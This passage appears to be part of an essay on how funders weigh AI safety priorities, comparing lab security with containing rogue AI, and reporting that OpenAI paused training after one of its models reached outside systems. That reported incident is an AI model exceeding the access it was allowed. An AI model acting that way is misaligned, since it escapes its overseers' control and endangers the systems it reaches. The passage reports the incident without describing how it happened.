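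Funders also consider how much others already spend on a problem (its neglectedness). Chaver's list of priorities excludes attacks on a company's own models, tests of hacking ability and the protection of critical infrastructure because they already have people and money. A donor might treat lab security the same way, reasoning that companies with billions to spend on computing can pay for their own security. That reasoning is weaker for containing rogue AI, which Chaver thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will work on.

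Shocks may matter more than any of this. OpenAI paused training after one of its models had reached outside systems, and years after people first warned that models might. The pause covered the company's largest planned run of trial-and-error learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Without OpenAI's own estimates from before and after the incident, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed its mind about the danger or only about how much another incident would hurt it.
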